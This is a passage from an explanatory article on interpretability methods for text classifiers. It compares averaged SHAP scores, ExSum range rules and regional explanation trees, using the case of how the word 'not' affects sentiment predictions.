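The evidence for submodular pick comes from tasks in which it matters little whether a word's score is positive or negative. Ribeiro and colleagues asked online workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk which of two classifiers would work better on new web pages about Christianity and atheism. Each person saw explanations of six documents, and people chose the better classifier much more often when submodular pick had selected the documents than when the selection was random. In another experiment, people without machine learning expertise improved a classifier by marking words for removal. Those shown documents chosen by submodular pick removed 200 words on average, compared with 157 for random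 selection, and their classifiers were more accurate on new pages. Both tasks depend on noticing words, such as "Posting", that should not count in either direction, and neither required people to notice that a word's direction depends on its context.

### Averaging scores inside a language model

Averaging can lose the direction of an effect even when nothing interacts. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, October 2026) illustrates this with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite a language model's internal numbers as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise. Xie and Al-Moubayed used a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features on GPT-2 Small, an old, small language model, as it processed film reviews from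 SST-2.

They trained two simple classifiers to predict a review's sentiment from the features and used SHAP to score each feature's part in the predictions. Then they switched off individual features in the language model and measured how much its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changed. For 100 sentences, they compared these changes with the SHAP scores for the same sentence and with each feature's average signed score over 2,000 sentences. The table shows rank correlations for features that were active in the sentence, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none:

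| What the scores should predict | Scores for that sentence | Averaged scores |
|---|---|---|
| Direction, linear classifier | +0.14 | −0.31 |
| Direction, small neural network | +0.09 | −0.44 |
| Size, linear classifier | +0.20 | +0.29 |
| Size, small neural network | +0.08 | +0.37 |

Averaging made the scores worse at predicting direction with both classifiers, although the scores for single sentences were also weak at this. It made them better at predicting size, but the difference was statistically significant only for the neural network. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that a method's ability to rank features by importance and its ability to predict their direction should be tested separately.

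For the linear classifier, much of the loss comes from how SHAP scores are calculated. A feature's score is its weight multiplied by the difference between its activity in the sentence and its average activity in a set of reference sentences. A feature with a positive weight therefore scores positive where it is more active than that average and negative where it is less active. Over many sentences from the same dataset as the reference sentences, these differences nearly cancel, and the sign of what remains depends largely on chance differences between the explained sentences and the reference sentences.

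The classifier's weights don't involve this subtraction, and they predicted the direction of a feature's effect better. In a related test that strengthened features instead of switching them off, the weights correlated at +0.41 with the direction of the effect, while the averaged SHAP scores correlated at −0.05. Because SHAP compares a feature's activity with its average, a sign change in its score may mean only that the feature was unusually active in one sentence and unusually inactive in another. LIME's word scores avoid this problem because they compare a word's presence with its absence.

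### Rules about ranges of scores

Zhou and colleagues replace the average with a rule that gives a range. Their framework is called ExSum, short for explanation summary. A rule names a set of words, such as all strongly positive ones, and the range in which their scores should fall. Where an anchor predicts the class of a text, an ExSum rule predicts the score of a word. Three measures describe its quality:

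coverage = share of all words in the dataset to which the rule applies

validity = share of those words whose scores fall in the range

sharpness = 1 − probability that the score of a randomly chosen word falls in the range

Sharpness is necessary because a rule that allows every score from −1 to 1 is always valid and tells a reader nothing.

Their main example uses SHAP to explain a film-review classifier built on RoBERTa, a language model closely related to BERT. They scaled the scores so that the largest had a size of 1. In one positive review, "memorable" scored 0.48. A reader might assume that even more positive words, such as "flawless" or "charming", would score at least as high. As an ExSum rule, that assumption covers 1.6% of the words in the dataset and is valid for only 3.1% of those words. To make it valid for 90%, Zhou and colleagues had to extend the rule's range of scores down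 to −0.01. About 71% of all words score within that wider range, so the rule is no longer very informative.

They then wrote nine rules for the same model using 300 sentences, and adjusted the ranges to reach a validity of about 90%:

| Words | Range of scores | Coverage | Validity | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation words | −1 to 0.002 | 1.2% | 89.5% | 65.1% |
| Strongly negative adjectives | −1 to −0.06 | 3.2% | 91.6% | 83.5% |
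| Other strongly negative words | −1 to −0.01 | 1.2% | 89.9% | 71.4% |
| Strongly positive words | 0.01 to 1 | 5.1% | 91.9% | 40.0% |
| Names of people | −0.06 to 0.10 | 2.4% | 90.9% | 28.4% |
| Function words | −0.07 to 0.12 on average | 47.5% | 90.8% | 23.5% |
| Words without sentiment | −0.15 to 0.15 | 17.1% | 90.0% | 15.6% |
| Weakly positive words | −0.11 to 1 | 15.4% | 91.2% | 11.3% |
| Weakly negative words | −1 to 0.05 | 5.7% | 91.7% | 31.4% |

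On 1,910 other sentences, the nine rules together had a validity of 89.4% and a sharpness of 26.2%. A randomly chosen score would have fallen in the predicted range about 74% of the time, so the rules improve modestly on guessing. Zhou and colleagues call the result "only a crude understanding". The rules are still more informative than a list of averages, because the table shows where the scores are predictable. A strongly negative adjective almost always lowers the output, while a weakly positive word can raise or lower it.

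### What ExSum found about negation

The negation rule covers "not", "n't", "no", "nothing" and any other word that a grammar program labels as a negation. Zhou and colleagues found that these words almost always had negative scores, whatever the sentiment of the review or of the word they modified. In the 2018 example, however, "not" had a positive score in "This movie is not bad".

The exceptions may matter, because most of them were clearly positive rather than slightly above zero. To raise the validity above 89.5%, Zhou and colleagues would have had to move the upper limit of the range from 0.002 to 0.1, which would have cut the sharpness to 11%. Very few negation words can therefore have scored between those limits. Some exceptions could come from phrases like "not bad". There were probably no more than about ten, since 1.2% of the words in 300 sentences is likely to be fewer than 100.

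A negative score for "not" in "not bad" wouldn't prove that RoBERTa handles the phrase incorrectly. Adding "not" to "bad" can raise the output, but "not" will still get a negative SHAP score if adding it without "bad" lowers the output by more.

The result also does not show that the 2018 example was a quirk of LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues explained an LSTM with LIME, while Zhou and colleagues explained RoBERTa with SHAP, so the difference could come from either the model or the explanation method. Explaining the same reviews with both methods on both models would show whether "not" in "not bad" scores positive for the LSTM and negative for RoBERTa under either method, which would make the models responsible, or whether its sign depends on the method.

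The mix of reviews could also be responsible. In the toy model, "not" would score negative 90% of the time if nine out of ten negated phrases were like "not good". Zhou and colleagues remark that the modified word made no difference, which counts against this explanation, but their validity figure covers all negation words together. An ExSum rule can depend on the rest of the sentence, so a researcher could write one rule for negated praise and another for negated criticism. If RoBERTa behaved like the toy model, the range of scores would be negative for negated praise and positive for negated criticism.

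Zhou and colleagues also tested ExSum on paraphrase detection, in which a model decides whether two questions have the same meaning. They used LIME to explain a BERT model, with positive scores counting as evidence that the questions match. The scores of negation words ranged from −0.21 to 0.01 when the model predicted that the questions differed, and from −0.10 to 0.24 when it predicted a match. This makes sense because a "not" in only one of two questions usually changes its meaning. If both questions contain "not", deleting one "not" makes the questions less alike, so the word can count in favour of a match.

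However, the range for predicted matches has a sharpness of only 7.2%, so about 93% of all words in the dataset have scores within it. The other kinds of words also had wider ranges when the model predicted a match. For example, when the same word appeared in both questions, its two scores usually differed by no more than 0.07 if the model predicted a difference, but by up to 0.18 if it predicted a match. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the model predicts a difference by default and that a match depends on all parts of both questions. The wide range for negation words in predicted matches may therefore have little to do with negation.

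The 2018 example shows that "not" can change sign, but not how often it does. In the best available count for film reviews, about one negation word in ten has a positive score. That count covers only one model and one explanation method, and the proportion could differ in a collection with more phrases like "not bad".

### Splitting the inputs into regions

Regional explanations search for the groups automatically, so a person doesn't have to choose them. They divide the inputs into regions within which each feature has nearly the same effect, and report the effects for each region separately. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023) introduced one such method, GADGET, in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*. In their example, a model predicts bike rentals, and the time of day has a different effect on working days and days off. The average over all days describes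 neither kind of day well, a problem they call aggregation bias.

*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that closely resembles "not". Part of a model's output is 3 × A × B, where B is +1 or −1 equally often. Increasing A by one adds 3 to the output when B is +1 and subtracts 3 when B is −1, so A's average effect is zero. Splitting the data by the value of B shows both effects.

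The usual way to find such a split is to grow a decision tree. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024) call their version FD-Trees in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*. For each possible split, the program measures how badly a sum of separate feature effects fits the model's outputs in the two resulting regions. It chooses the split with the smallest error, then divides the new regions in the same way.

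The toy model, for example, outputs 0.90 for "good", 0.10 for "bad", 0.15 for "not good" and 0.85 for "not bad". Averaged over both adjectives, "not" has no effect. The average output is 0.525 for the texts with "good" and 0.475 for those with "bad". Adding these separate effects gives an estimate that is off by 0.375 on every text. If the program splits the texts by adjective, the error disappears, and "not" has an effect of +0.75 in the "bad" region and −0.75 in the "good" region.

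Splitting by "not" would remove the error just as well. Replacing "bad" with "good" would raise the output by 0.80 in texts without "not" and lower it by 0.70 in texts with it. But within each region, either all texts would contain "not" or none would, so the explanation would give the word no effect. A program that only reduces interactions has no information about which of the two words the user is asking about, so anyone who wants a statement about "not" has to forbid splits on that word.

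GADGET and FD-Trees mainly differ in how much computation they repeat. GADGET grows separate trees for different explanation methods and recalculates SHAP scores after each split. An FD-Tree calculates all the outputs it needs in advance, and the same tree works for several explanation methods.

On tables of data, a few splits can be enough. The *GRANITE* paper tested its more general method on a bike rental model with ten features, and measured the gap between effects that include interactions and those that leave them out. For one type of model, a single split reduced this gap to 30% of its original size. Two levels of splits reduced it to 12%, and three levels, which create at most eight regions, reduced it to 4%.

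### Do regions suit text?

Methods like FD-Trees combine feature values from different cases. With tabular data, a program can easily take the temperature from one day and the hour from another. Text is harder because a program that takes "not" from one review and inserts it into another must decide where to put it, and the position affects the meaning.

The number of features is another obstacle. Laberge and colleagues used 600 cases for their calculations. With 600 reviews and a vocabulary of 10,000 words, adding or removing each word in each review would take about 6 million runs of the classifier. The program would then need separate splits for "bad", "dull", "boring" and every other adjective that changes the effect of "not", but a tree with three levels allows only seven splits. Herbinger and colleagues acknowledge that their method works best when effects change abruptly between a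 few regions, and they applied it only to tabular data.

A tree could handle negation much more easily if the data included a column for the sentiment of the word that "not" modifies. A single split on that column might separate "not bad" and "not dull" from "not good" and "not funny". But someone would have to define the column first, as Zhou and colleagues had to define their groups of words, because regional methods can only use existing categories.

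*Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations* (2020) proposes a related method that doesn't need such a table. It fits LIME-style explanations to many examples at once, with a penalty that pulls the explanations of related examples together. Without the penalty, each example has its own LIME explanation. As the penalty grows, the explanations merge into clusters and finally into one explanation for the whole dataset. These merges form a tree that a user can read at any level. In the toy model, "not" would have its average score at the top of the tree and its two original scores at the bottom. Between these levels, the clusters depend partly on which examples the user marks as related.

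In *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping*, Laberge and Ahmad combine features that interact instead of dividing the inputs. They prove that if the groups don't interact with each other, a single explanation is best by all the measures of faithfulness they consider. In the toy model, "not bad" would be one unit with a score of +0.35 and "not good" another with −0.35. Those scores are accurate, but "not" would no longer have a score of its own. Laberge and Ahmad tested the method on tabular data and images.

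*Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) applies regional explanations to models that summarize text. It uses them to reduce disagreement between explanation methods, rather than to describe how one word's effect varies between sentences.

### Choosing the categories

Any general statement about "not" depends on how finely we divide its uses. If the categories are too broad, opposite effects cancel out or produce a range too wide to be useful. If they are too narrow, the summary fits the sentences used to create it but fails on others.

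Zhou and colleagues measured this overfitting by giving every word its own range, based on explanations of 30 sentences, which produced more than 500 rules. The rules were valid by design for all the words in those 30 sentences, but for only 78% of the words they covered in new sentences. When submodular pick chose the 30 sentences, the rules covered 57% of the words in new sentences instead of 51%, but their validity fell to 73%. Submodular pick favours sentences with new words, so common words appear less often in its selection and their ranges are less reliable.

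The same happened with paraphrases. More than 2,000 rules for single words had a validity of 90.8% on the sentences used to write them, but 84.4% on new ones. The researchers also wrote 11 rules by hand, using meaningful categories instead of single words. These rules had nearly the same sharpness but generalised better, with validity falling only from 90.3% to 90.0%.

Good categories take time to develop. Zhou and colleagues spent about three hours on each set of rules, using an interface that tuned the ranges automatically. That is reasonable for an important classifier, but a new model or explanation method requires at least new ranges and perhaps new categories. The categories also depend on the task. The sentiment rules needed a sentiment score for each word, which the SST dataset provides, and the paraphrase rules needed to identify words that appeared in both questions. Adjusting the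 ranges can't make up for a relevant property that is missing from the data.

A statement about a negation word should account for the sentiment of the word it modifies, but that doesn't distinguish "not just bad" from "not bad". Adding a category for "not just" would fix that case, but other phrases would need their own categories.

Narrow categories also need more data. If negated criticism made up a tenth of all negations, 300 sentences like those in SST would contain fewer than ten examples, too few to estimate a range and test it on separate sentences. A researcher would need at least 3,000 sentences to find 100 examples.

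Writing test sentences is faster than combining explanations. A researcher could put 100 negative adjectives into "This movie is not ___", run the classifier on each sentence with and without "not", and count how often "not" raises the output. Those 200 runs would directly show how "not" affects the output for this type of sentence.
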